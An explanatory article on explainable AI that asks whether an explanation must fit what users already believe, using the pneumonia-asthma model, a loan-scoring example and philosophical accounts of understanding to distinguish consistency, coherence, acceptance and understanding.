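# Understanding in explainable AI: must an explanation agree with what the user already believes?

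## Background: explanations of AI systems and the demand that they fit prior beliefs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Its methods explain either a single output, such as why a bank's system rejected a particular loan application, or a whole system, such as how that system treats applicants in general. The literature calls the person who receives an explanation the explainee. Explainees range from engineers looking for a fault to patients and loan applicants affected by a decision.

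Early AI programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections, applied rules written by people and could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules it had used. Most current systems contain no such rules. A machine-learning model starts as a general mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure changes step by step until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides what any one parameter should stand for. In a neural network, each output depends on many parameters at once, so a person can inspect all of them and still not know why the model rated a particular patient as high risk.

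Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, adopt the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between two sources of this opacity. A company may keep secret a system that its own engineers understand well, or the system may be too complex for any human to follow. Publishing the code and parameters removes the first source but does little about the second. Sokol and Flach add that opacity is a matter of degree and varies from person to person, since people have different background knowledge (the concepts, facts and skills an explainee needs in order to use an explanation).

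### Kinds of explanation

One way to avoid this difficulty is to use only models that people can read, such as a small decision tree, a short list of if-then rules, or a weighted sum of a few features (inputs such as age or blood pressure). The same model makes the prediction and supplies the explanation, so the two are always consistent. Researchers disagree about how much this restriction reduces accuracy.

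The alternative is to leave the complex model as it is and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how far it pushed a particular output up or down. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates this number by averaging what the feature adds to the output over all combinations of the other features. For an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and the result is a saliency map, shading over the image that marks the areas that most affected the output.

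Other methods build a simpler model, called a surrogate, to stand in for the complex one. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does this for one case at a time. It generates many artificial cases around the real one, runs the complex model on each, gives more weight to those close to the real case, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results. The weights in that sum are the explanation, so LIME also produces a feature attribution. It works with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. However, the surrogate may not match the complex model, and because LIME draws its artificial cases at random, two runs on the same case may give different explanations. Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation describes what the system did.

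A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had had one fewer active loan. Sokol and Flach (2020) use a similar example in *Explainability Fact Sheets* to point out that applicants prefer a counterfactual they can act on, such as one about paying back a loan rather than one about their age. Sokol and Flach also warn against reading such statements causally. These counterfactuals describe how the model's output would change, which may be a poor guide to what causes people to default.

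Large language models have added another kind of explanation, because a user can ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply is fluent and often sounds reasonable, but the model generates it as it generates any other text, with no guarantee that it matches the computation behind the original answer.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large project on cost-effective health care tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for people who do not need a hospital. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one of the project's datasets, the network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that is easier to interpret. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly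 chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The project still decided against using the networks on patients.

The deciding evidence came from a different model, which the researchers had trained to produce readable rules. It was less accurate than the network, and it learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In his talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Rich Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the project, recalls that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they replied that the pattern in the data was probably real. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as urgent cases and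 often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

This explanation of the pattern is very plausible, but it is best treated as likely rather than certain. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the paper that made the case well known, states as a fact that such patients usually went directly to intensive care. In his talk, however, Caruana says "probably" several times and presents the explanation as what the doctors worked out when asked.

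If the account is right, the rule and the doctors' belief concern different things. The rule reflects how patients fared under the care they received, and under that care the asthma patients did better. The doctors' belief is about how dangerous pneumonia is for someone with asthma, especially without prompt treatment. A model used to decide who gets a hospital bed should estimate that danger, but this one had learned outcomes under existing care. Used as planned, it might have sent asthma patients home because of survival rates that were the result of hospital care. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths would be right to keep the pattern in the model.

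The researchers could also have fixed the asthma rule in the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients. But they worried about what else the network might have learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. No one could check, so the team chose logistic regression. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change its sign.

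Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets with a newer kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, each described by 46 features taken from the patient's history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray; 1,542 of them, or 10.86%, had died. The model is a sum:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that turns the value of one feature into points of risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. A reader can view every curve as a graph. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then converts the total into a probability of death. The baseline corresponds to about 10%. Being under 50 subtracts roughly a quarter of a point, being 86 adds about a third, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%. With 46 single curves and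 10 pairs, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, which are much harder to read.

The model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. This time the pattern was visible in the second graph, and it was easy to fix by deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma adds risk. The graphs also showed two more suspicious patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients too. Caruana and colleagues again suspected that the reason was earlier and more aggressive care, and they wanted further investigation before anyone edited those terms.

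Even a model of this kind can be too large to read in full. For a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the same method produced more than 4,000 terms from data with 3,956 features. Caruana and colleagues picked three patients and discussed only the six terms that added most to each one's risk.

### From what people accept to what systems should do

An accurate explanation of the pneumonia model includes the fact that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which a doctor will find hard to believe. Some XAI researchers count this conflict with the doctor's beliefs as a defect in the explanation. The idea that an explanation should fit prior beliefs comes from research on how people explain things to one another, and it reached computer science mainly through a long review by Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne.

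Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. After surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, he reported that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two causes rather than the complete list, find causes more satisfying than statistics, and treat explaining as a kind of conversation. Miller named four criteria as the most important when people judge an explanation: probability, simplicity, generality and "coherence with prior beliefs", meaning what a person believed before receiving the explanation.

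People give probability less weight than one would expect when they judge explanations. "Faulty seals" is a better explanation of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although the oxygen is certain and the seals are only a likely cause. Miller illustrates the roles of simplicity and generality with an experiment in which participants read about Cheryl, who has gained weight, feels tired and has nausea. They preferred the explanation that she is pregnant to a combination of three separate causes, one for each symptom. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo later found that people still leaned towards the simpler explanation, though less strongly, when they had figures showing that the combination was more likely.

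Miller's review offers less support for coherence with prior beliefs. He takes the criterion from the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, adds that the theory matches how people judge explanations, and concludes that people are "more likely to accept explanations if they are consistent with their prior beliefs". The experiment with Cheryl did not test this. The claim is also about acceptance, meaning whether people take an explanation to be true or good enough to act on. Someone can accept an explanation that misdescribes the system or reject one that describes it correctly.

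Miller mostly reports how people behave, but he also gives designers some advice. If an explanation is meant to create trust, he recommends weighing simplicity, generality and coherence "beside or even above likelihood". If it is meant to give the most likely causes, he recommends using these criteria only to choose among the likely ones.

Christoph Molnar summarizes the review for practitioners in his online textbook on interpretable machine learning. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, he states the point without these conditions: "Good explanations are consistent with prior beliefs." He bases this on confirmation bias, the tendency to ignore or devalue information that conflicts with what one already believes. He gives the example of a model that has learned that, for a few houses, more floor space lowers the price, while buyers believe the opposite. The designer can constrain the model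 so that price only rises with size, though Molnar warns that building prior beliefs into models would probably reduce their accuracy drastically. The constraint changes the model itself, so that an honest explanation of it no longer surprises buyers. Molnar also says that none of his advice on human-friendly explanations applies to people who are debugging a model or are legally required to state every factor, because they need a complete account.

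*Explainability Fact Sheets* goes furthest in demanding that explanations fit prior beliefs. In it, Sokol and Flach propose that every explanation method should come with a standard sheet describing its properties. One part of the sheet lists eleven usability requirements, of which the seventh is coherence: "any explainable system should be consistent with the explainee's prior knowledge". To meet this requirement, a system would need some representation of what the particular explainee believes, because otherwise, they point out, there is nothing for the explanation to be coherent with. Their justification is again that people more readily accept an explanation whose arguments fit their beliefs.

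Sokol and Flach soften the coherence requirement. They call coherence highly subjective and ask, at minimum, only for agreement with universal laws such as the ordering of numbers. They also want explanations to be novel enough to surprise the explainee a little, and would preserve consistency with the explainee's picture of the subject only "as long as it is correct". They concede that a method can rarely meet every requirement at once. Still, they write that any approach should aim to satisfy all the usability requirements, and in their sheet for LIME they recorded that it does not model coherence.

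So a finding about which explanations people accept has become a standard for the systems that produce them. This step needs an argument, because people also accept things for bad reasons, and confirmation bias, which both Molnar and the *Fact Sheets* cite in support, is normally classed as an error. The first usability requirement on the same list is soundness, meaning that an explanation should be truthful about the underlying model. In the pneumonia case, a truthful explanation would include the fact that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The doctors correctly believed that asthma is dangerous, so the exception for mistaken beliefs does not apply. At least on the most obvious of several readings of "consistent", no explanation of that model could have been both sound and consistent with what the doctors believed.

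An explanation of an AI system might have to agree with what the user already believes for the user to understand the system. Or agreement might only make understanding easier, or only lead the user to accept the explanation. Which of these is true depends on what understanding a system requires beyond receiving correct information about it.

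## What "consistent with prior beliefs" can mean

Miller, like Sokol and Flach, calls his criterion coherence and explains it as consistency with what the explainee believes. The two words differ in meaning, and XAI researchers also use both for things unrelated to prior beliefs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews how more than 300 papers evaluate explanations and lists twelve properties. On that list, "consistency" means that a method gives identical explanations for identical inputs. "Coherence" concerns users and means how well an explanation agrees with background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus.

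Nauta and colleagues call this external coherence, to distinguish it from internal coherence, which is whether the parts of an explanation fit together. If a bank's explanation gives an applicant's high income as a reason both for refusing a loan and for granting it, the explanation lacks internal coherence, whatever the applicant believes. An explanation whose parts fit together can still conflict with what she knows about lending.

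*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) uses "coherent" in another way, for a mental picture that later observations do not contradict. Someone who watches a ball disappear under a cup and thinks it still exists has a coherent picture, because the ball is there when the cup comes off. Coherence in this sense depends on what the explainee observes later, not on whether the explanation fits her prior beliefs.

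### Six relations between an explanation and a set of beliefs

Let K be everything the explainee believes before receiving the explanation, and let E be the explanation. At least six relations between them could count as agreement:

- Inclusion: E is already in K.
- Consistency: E does not contradict K, so E and everything in K can be true together.
- Coherence: E and K support or explain one another.
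- Probability: E is probable given K.
- Resemblance: E is like the explanation the explainee would have given.
- Shared concepts: E uses only concepts that the explainee has.

Inclusion implies some of the others. If K is free of contradictions and already contains E, then E cannot contradict K, and the explainee must have the concepts in E. But inclusion does not guarantee coherence or resemblance. For example, a loan applicant may believe that the bank's model counts the letters in her surname because an employee once told her so, even though nothing else she knows about lending supports the claim. If someone asked her why the bank had refused her, she might still name her income.

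Consistency is a weak requirement. The explanation that the model lowered her score because she applied on a Tuesday contradicts nothing she believes, although she finds it improbable and would never have thought of it. An explanation can be consistent with her beliefs even when she lacks the concepts it uses, because she has no beliefs about them for the explanation to contradict. Sokol and Flach contrast explaining a prediction by a room's temperature with explaining it by "a squared sum of a room temperature and its height", a quantity few people have any opinion about. Nauta and colleagues treat human-understandable concepts as a property of an explanation's content, separate from coherence, which concerns the user.

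A coherent explanation can also be improbable. Suppose the applicant considers a story in which the bank hired a stricter manager, the manager told the developers to give more weight to existing debts, and they retrained the model a week before she applied. Each part helps to explain the next. But if she gives the first part a probability of 60%, and each later part 60% given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%.

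More surprisingly, an explanation can be probable and still contradict K. An engineer might be 99% confident, for each of a model's 100 features, that the model handles it correctly, and count all 100 of these claims among her beliefs. If the possible faults are independent, the chance that the model handles every feature correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So even before the model made a bad prediction, the explanation that it mishandles at least one feature was already about 63% probable for her, although it contradicts her 100 beliefs taken together. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who believes every sentence in a book but still expects the book to contain a mistake.

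The paradox needs beliefs that fall short of certainty. It cannot arise in the account of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, which *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) examines, because there a person accepts a claim as knowledge only if its probability is 1. Gärdenfors's account is useful for a different distinction. The probability of E is one thing, and the probability that E gives to the event it explains is another. Gärdenfors requires an explanation to raise the probability of the event. Since the person asking already knows that the event happened, its probability is already 1 and cannot rise. The account therefore first removes the event from the person's beliefs, changing as little else as possible. Writing X for the event, the condition is then

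P(X | E) > P(X),

with both probabilities taken from the reduced beliefs. Suppose that a clerk typed an income of 3,000 instead of 30,000. Such an error may happen once in a thousand applications, but it makes a refusal nearly certain. An improbable explanation can thus remove all surprise about the event.

Inclusion is usually a fault in an explanation. Miller reports an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. They chose causes that they thought the listener did not know. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), earlier formal accounts, including Gärdenfors's, stipulate that an explanation must supply unknown information. The paper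 instead derives this requirement from the assumption that speakers try to be useful, which allows for exceptions where a cause the listener already knows makes a good explanation.

How closely two explanations resemble each other depends on what one compares. An applicant who thinks that debts raise her risk score would name her two active loans as the most important factor. A feature attribution might also rank the loans first but show them lowering her score, perhaps because the model has learned that people with loans have passed earlier checks. A measure that compares only features would count the two explanations as alike, although they disagree about whether the loans raise or lower her score. Resemblance may still affect how people interpret an explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto, in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people project their own beliefs onto an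 AI system and interpret its explanations by comparing them with the ones they would give themselves.

### Beliefs about the world, the system and explanations

In the pneumonia case, the truthful explanation is that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk of dying. A doctor can accept this claim about the model while remaining certain that asthma is dangerous. The two would conflict only if the explanation were that asthma actually lowers the risk.

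Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a notation that keeps such claims apart. A function f gives the true answer for every case, a function g gives the model's answer, and z marks the cases where the two differ. A person has beliefs about each, which Chen and colleagues write as fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ. The doctor's belief about asthma is part of fᴴ, her picture of the world. The explanation comes from g and bears on gᴴ, her picture of the system. A contradiction needs a further belief to connect the two:

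- World: Asthma raises the risk of dying from pneumonia.
- System: The model treats asthma as lowering that risk.
- Link: Whatever the model treats as lowering the risk does lower it.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. If a doctor believes World and Link, the explanation contradicts her beliefs. If she believes World but has no opinion about Link, there is no contradiction, and she can conclude that the model is wrong about asthma.

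Link is a stronger belief than trust in the model's accuracy. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation establishes only what the model computes. It holds that even good evidence that the model's predictions are accurate does not justify inferring that a relation inside the model corresponds to a structure in the world. A doctor could therefore rely on the pneumonia model's predictions in general and still reject Link. The three sentences also conflict only if "risk" means the same thing in each. A doctor who distinguishes risk under existing care from risk without prompt treatment can keep a version of Link.

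A person who does face the contradiction has to give something up, and Chen and colleagues describe two possibilities using a model that detects fake hotel reviews. The explanation highlights the word "Chicago". One reader thinks a city's name should not affect whether a review is fake, and so trusts the prediction less, which amounts to giving up Link. Another reader works out why the word might matter, and so changes a belief about the world. The fake reviews in this dataset came from paid online workers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood.

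A post-hoc explanation gives the user a third option, which is to doubt the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who see an unexpected explanation cannot confidently tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation method. The pneumonia researchers could rule out the method because the asthma rule was part of the model.

Wording can hide the difference between a claim about the model and a claim about the world. Miller reports research by Malle and colleagues on how people explain human actions. If someone asks why a woman went back into her house, the answer "the key is still in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees with her, while "she thinks the key is still in the house" leaves this open. A screen that shows "low risk because of asthma" likewise leaves out any mention of the model, so a doctor could easily read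 it as a medical claim. Extending the research to software is an inference, but it suggests that some apparent conflicts with prior beliefs come only from the phrasing.

Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, includes this distinction in her requirement. She wants explanations to fit warranted beliefs, such as the belief that obesity raises the chance of a heart attack, but adds that an explanation describing how a model's output contradicts accepted knowledge also qualifies. A truthful explanation of the pneumonia model can therefore meet her requirement.

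Other versions of the demand are less clear about what the beliefs concern. Sokol and Flach mean the explainee's beliefs about "the matter that is being predicted and explained", which are mostly beliefs about the world. The example in *Human-friendly Explanations* is a belief that larger houses cost more. If K contains only beliefs about the world and E is about the system, then E almost never contradicts K, so the requirement excludes almost no explanations. Constraining the model so that its prices rise with floor space makes g match the buyers' fᴴ on this point, but it does not help explain a model without the constraint.

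People also have beliefs about what a proper explanation looks like. A doctor may think that it should name a process in the body. A list of 46 weights will then disappoint her because it falls short of that standard, even if it contradicts nothing she believes about pneumonia or the model. Only the further claim that the list is a proper explanation would contradict her beliefs. Zukerman treats agreement with established practice as a separate virtue and applies it to how a system generates explanations, not to individual explanations.

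### What agreement might be needed for

The claim that an explanation must agree with prior beliefs may mean that, without such agreement, the user could not comprehend the explanation (grasp its content), would not accept it, would not come to understand the system, or would have a worse explanation. NIST (2021), the United States standards institute, has separate principles for whether users can understand an explanation and whether it correctly reflects the system's process. An explanation can meet one and fail the other.

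Six relations, three objects of belief and four outcomes give 72 possible versions of the thesis. The table lists the ones that matter most.

| Version of the thesis | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To comprehend E, the user must have the concepts in E. | Trivial | Grasping a claim includes grasping its concepts. |
| To comprehend E, the user must hold no belief that E contradicts. | Plainly false | The doctors knew what the asthma rule meant, which is why it worried them. |
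| To accept E, a user who avoids contradictions must have no remaining belief that E contradicts. | Trivial | The user can drop the old belief. |
| To accept E, the user must have found it probable beforehand. | Plainly false as a strict rule, worth arguing about as a tendency | People do change their minds, and experiments can measure how readily. |
| To understand the system, the user must already believe E. | Plainly false | Nobody could learn about a system from an explanation. |
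| To understand the system, the user must agree with the model about the world. | Plainly false | Nobody could understand a model while knowing that it was wrong. |
| To understand the system, the user must be able to fit E together with other beliefs. | Worth arguing about | A collection of unconnected facts may fall short of understanding. |
| A good explanation agrees with whatever the user believes about the system. | Plainly false if a good explanation must be truthful | No truthful explanation agrees with a false belief about the system. |
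| Agreement with the user's beliefs is one merit of an explanation among several. | Worth arguing about | Agreement may make an explanation easier to use, and it may also hide a fault in the model. |

Some of these versions are appealing because they are ambiguous about time. An explanation may need to fit what users believe after they have thought it through, and by then they may have given up several earlier beliefs. Coherence would then be important, but prior beliefs would have no special authority. Similarly, Chen and colleagues avoid the word "prior" because an explanation can bring to mind knowledge that a person was not using before, as when the word "Chicago" makes a reader think about how people invent hotel stays.

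Chen and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the user has no relevant prior beliefs. An alien who knows no human language watches a model sort texts by topic. An explanation highlights "basketball" in a text that the model has labelled as sport. The alien sees the word only as a string of symbols, but can learn that the model connects this string with this label, and so predict the model better. The alien cannot learn from the explanation whether the label is right. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation that depends only on the model adds no information about the true answer once a person has seen the model's answer. Spotting the model's errors therefore requires some knowledge of the subject. The proof assumes that people make ideal use of the information they have.

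The alien has no beliefs about the topics of human texts, so every explanation is consistent with its beliefs about them, but none coheres with them. Chen and colleagues measure understanding of a model by how well a person predicts its answers. By that measure, the alien can come to understand the model, so understanding a model does not require coherence with beliefs about the world. A critic could reply that the alien has only a growing list of correct facts about which strings go with which labels, and does not yet understand anything.

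## Understanding a system and having information about it

Whether the alien's list of correct facts counts as understanding depends on what else understanding requires. A loan applicant is an easier case because she at least knows what the words mean.

### An applicant who can recite the weights

A bank refuses a woman a loan. When she asks why, a clerk tells her that income had a weight of 0.4 and debt a weight of 0.6. Both numbers are correct and she can repeat them, but she cannot say what would have changed the decision.

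Part of her trouble is missing information. Suppose the bank's model is

score = 0.4 × income points − 0.6 × debt points

and the bank approves scores of 10 or more. One income point stands for €1,000 of yearly income, and one debt point for €500 of debt. She earns €55,000 and owes €15,000, which makes 55 income points and 30 debt points, so her score is 22 − 18 = 4. She is six short. Earning €15,000 more would close the gap. So would paying off €5,000, or earning €6,000 more and paying off €3,000. She can work out none of this from the two weights, because the clerk left out the minus sign, the units and the threshold. She cannot even conclude that debt matters more than income. With these units, a euro of debt counts three times as much as a euro of yearly income, but if a debt point stood for €5,000, it would count less than a third as much.

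Suppose the bank sends her the whole formula, with the units and the threshold, and she learns it by heart. She then has all the information about the model, but she may still not know what to do about her refusal. The bank could add that paying off €5,000 would have been enough, but she still would not know whether she would be approved if she could pay off only €4,000 and expected a small raise. There are too many such combinations for any list of facts to cover, but someone who can use the formula can work out the answer for each one.

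The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction in February 2025. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which concerned an automated credit assessment, it ruled that handing over a formula is not a sufficient explanation. One reason for such a rule is that a bank could truthfully disclose everything and still leave the applicant no better able to respond to the decision.

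### Grasping, abilities and knowledge of an explanation

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Páez (2019) describes a man in much the same position. All he knows about global warming is that greenhouse gases cause most of it, which he has heard many times from serious news outlets. He cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. In Páez's view, he knows why the earth is warming but does not understand why.

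Philosophers disagree about what such a person lacks. Many say it is a "grasp" of how the facts connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Jonathan Kvanvig's view that a person who understands grasps the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. But "grasp" is close to a metaphor, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* criticizes Kvanvig for never developing it. Stephen Grimm does develop it. He holds that people understand structures whose parts depend on one another, and that grasping such a structure means being able to anticipate how a change in one part would change the others or leave them unchanged. He compares this to having a map whose values can move. The applicant who has memorized the formula has the connections on paper, but she can't anticipate how the result would change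 if she owed less.

Alison Hills is more specific. She names six abilities that a person needs in order to understand why something is so. Applied to the refusal, the applicant must be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why the bank refused her;
- explain the refusal in her own words;
- conclude from her income and debts that the bank would refuse, or probably would;
- draw the corresponding conclusion for a similar case with different figures;
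- give the right reason when told of the refusal;
- give the right reason for a similar decision when told of that one.

On the plainest reading of Hills, anyone who lacks one of these abilities does not understand why, though she adds that people can have them to different degrees. Someone with a good memory might manage the fifth by reciting. The fourth and sixth are harder to fake because they involve a new case, such as the applicant's finances with €5,000 less debt.

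None of the six abilities requires the user to have expected the explanation or found it plausible. A doctor could have all six regarding the pneumonia model's low risk score for a patient with asthma and still be convinced that the score is dangerous.

Kareem Khalifa measures understanding against an ideal, which is knowing a good and correct explanation. People understand better the closer they come to having the benefits of that knowledge. The applicant who knows two weights has a fragment of an explanation, so on this view she understands a little. Khalifa also requires that a person reach the belief that one thing explains another through a reliable ability to evaluate explanations, so memorizing the right words is not enough. Suppose a friend tells the applicant that the bank refuses everyone who owes more than €10,000. If she can use the formula, she can see that this is wrong, because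 someone who earns €90,000 and owes €20,000 scores 36 − 24 = 12 and gets the loan. If she has only memorized the formula, she cannot judge whether her friend's explanation or the bank's is correct.

Grimm, Hills and Khalifa would all say, for much the same reason, that the applicant who recites the formula falls well short of understanding. They disagree about what understanding consists of. Khalifa thinks the abilities involved are nothing special, since scientists use them whenever they test one hypothesis against another. Christoph Kelp objects to ability accounts by imagining a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference. He thinks this being understands everything. A defender of abilities can deny that, and the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already think that understanding is a kind of knowledge. The example also matters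 little for bank customers, who cannot store every answer in advance and have to work some out.

### The Chinese Room and the clerk who calculates by hand

In John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up which characters to send back, and they take him for a fluent speaker. Searle used the example to argue against the claim that a computer could understand a language merely by running the right program. Sokol and Flach apply it to people who receive explanations, arguing that reciting something does not show comprehension and that people can operate a system without understanding its mechanism. They make the same point about simulatability, a common standard for readable models, which a model meets if a person can carry out its calculation.

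On Khalifa's account the man does not understand the conversation, because he has no beliefs about its subject and so knows no explanation of anything in it. On Grimm's account he may grasp how the parts of the rule book depend on one another, since he may see very well how a different incoming character would lead to a different outgoing one, but he grasps nothing about the subject of the questions. A researcher who marked only his written answers would wrongly credit him with the abilities Hills describes. Asked in Chinese to explain something, he passes out an excellent explanation, but the words are not his own and he can do nothing with them once he leaves the room.

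A bank clerk could be in the same position if she worked out scores by hand from two columns labelled A and B without being told what they contained. She could say exactly which changes in A or B would turn a refusal into an approval, which is more than the applicant could do. But she could not tell the applicant why the bank refused the loan, because "column B was too high" would mean nothing to either of them.

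Sokol and Flach conclude that replicating a process does not imply understanding the underlying phenomenon. This seems right about lending but goes too far if applied to the model, since the clerk knows how each input affects the score and can use that knowledge on cases she has never seen. Similarly, once the alien can predict labels for new texts, it understands something about the model, though nothing about sport.

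### Understanding one decision and understanding a model

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, distinguish two kinds of understanding. Understanding-why concerns one fact or event, for example, why a house burned down. Objectual understanding concerns a whole subject or system, such as politics or a machine. Páez applies this distinction to explainable AI. Explaining a single decision after the fact seems to aim at understanding-why, and making a model transparent seems to aim at objectual understanding of the model.

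He then argues, following Grimm, that the two are the same kind of understanding at different scales. A person who understands why something happened can say what would have happened under other conditions, which requires knowing something about the larger system. For example, nobody can work out how a volcanic eruption affects global temperatures without a basic idea of how the atmosphere behaves. So understanding one of a model's decisions requires some objectual understanding of the model.

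The step most open to doubt is the claim that answering what-if questions requires knowledge of the system. Many explanation tools let a user change an input and see how the output changes. The applicant could enter lower debts on the bank's website until it approved her, and so learn what debt would have got her the loan without knowing anything about the formula. Páez replies that such a user only generalizes from a few trials, whereas genuine counterfactual reasoning starts from knowledge of how the model works.

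The loan formula partly supports him. If the website displays scores, three well-chosen trials are enough to recover the whole formula, provided the applicant knows the model adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Without that knowledge, she can't be sure of the result of a fourth trial, because the model might treat debts above some limit quite differently. She therefore needs to know a fact about the model as a whole to go beyond the trials, but it is a small one. "Some objectual understanding" may mean no more than knowing what sort of formula the model uses, and a user who only needs to know about one change doesn't need even that.

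Everyday explanations can often be short because the listener already has the wider understanding they depend on. Grimm's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is someone who arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic". The listener understands because she already knows how cars and streets behave, and so can tell that leaving earlier or taking the train would have helped. Hearing "your debts" from a bank works the same way for someone who knows how lenders think. Such a short explanation is riskier with a machine-learning model, because the listener fills in the rest from what she knows about human loan officers.

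Páez also borrows from psychology the distinction between functional and mechanistic understanding. The functional explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that its owner set it for seven, and the mechanistic one is that a circuit closed. He thinks that methods such as LIME, which only observe how outputs vary with inputs, give functional understanding at best. He mainly worries that a relation between inputs and outputs may hold in past data and fail later. For example, the low death rate of asthma patients in the pneumonia data would probably not have lasted if hospitals had changed how they treated them. He adds that when a decision causes harm, nobody can settle who is responsible from a record of past accuracy alone.

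Páez's own remedy is a surrogate model, such as a small decision tree. He compares it to a subway map, which distorts distances so that passengers can find their way (whether understanding can rest on such distortions is a separate dispute). This fits awkwardly with his complaint about LIME, because a decision tree that imitates a neural network usually learns from the network's inputs and outputs, as LIME does, and so reveals no more of the mechanism. The tree can still cover more cases than one applicant's experiments, and Páez insists that users must learn where it fails to match the network. But it is doubtful whether broader coverage should count as a different kind of understanding.

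### Testing for understanding

XAI researchers have to measure understanding, so it is convenient to describe it in terms of abilities, which can be observed in what people do. The abilities-based account developed for XAI sorts these abilities into six clusters, which the table applies to the bank's model.

| Ability | Example with the loan model | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Seeing that "4" is a credit score and means a refusal | Show the result and ask what it means. |
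| Assessing | Noticing that a decision or the reason for it is inadequate | Show two equally accurate models that use different features and ask which one to trust. |
| Predicting | Saying what the model will decide about a new applicant | Show new cases and compare the answers with the model's. |
| Intervening | Finding a change that leads to a wanted result | Ask which inputs would have to change to turn a refusal into an approval, or ask a developer to repair a fault. |
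| Explaining | Saying which inputs and steps led to a decision | Show a wrong decision and ask what caused it. |
| Designing | Specifying the parts of a model and how they work together | Ask for a working copy, built by choosing every weight by hand. |

The order runs roughly from easy to hard. Predicting means reasoning from an applicant's figures to a score, while intervening means reasoning backwards from the score of 10 she needs to the figures that would produce it. Training a neural network on old loan records does not count as designing, because the developer never specifies how the network reaches its decisions. Experiments with ordinary users rarely test for designing.

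A person can have a harder ability without an easier one. An engineer may be able to explain every step of the calculation and still fail to notice that the decision was unreasonable, because she knows nothing about lending. Assessing a decision depends heavily on knowledge of the subject, which the alien also lacked.

People also need different abilities for different purposes. To get a loan next time, the applicant needs to be able to change her own figures in a way that changes the decision. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to assess the reasons for the refusal. An auditor needs to predict whether the model will keep treating groups of applicants fairly, and a developer who finds that it does not needs to be able to change the model. One explanation is unlikely to serve all these purposes.

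Someone may pass a test of ability by repeating an explanation without understanding it, but asking them to rephrase it will usually reveal this. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem when a model has only two outputs. Someone who tosses a coin will correctly predict half of the bank's decisions on average, and will get ten out of ten about once in a thousand attempts. If the bank refuses 80% of applicants, a participant who always answers "refused" will be right 80% of the time without understanding the system. A good test therefore balances the two outcomes and includes cases close to the threshold. A person may also understand the system but fail the test, perhaps because she cannot put what she knows into words. Abilities are evidence of understanding. Critics have argued that they are only its consequences, but those consequences are what a loan applicant wants.

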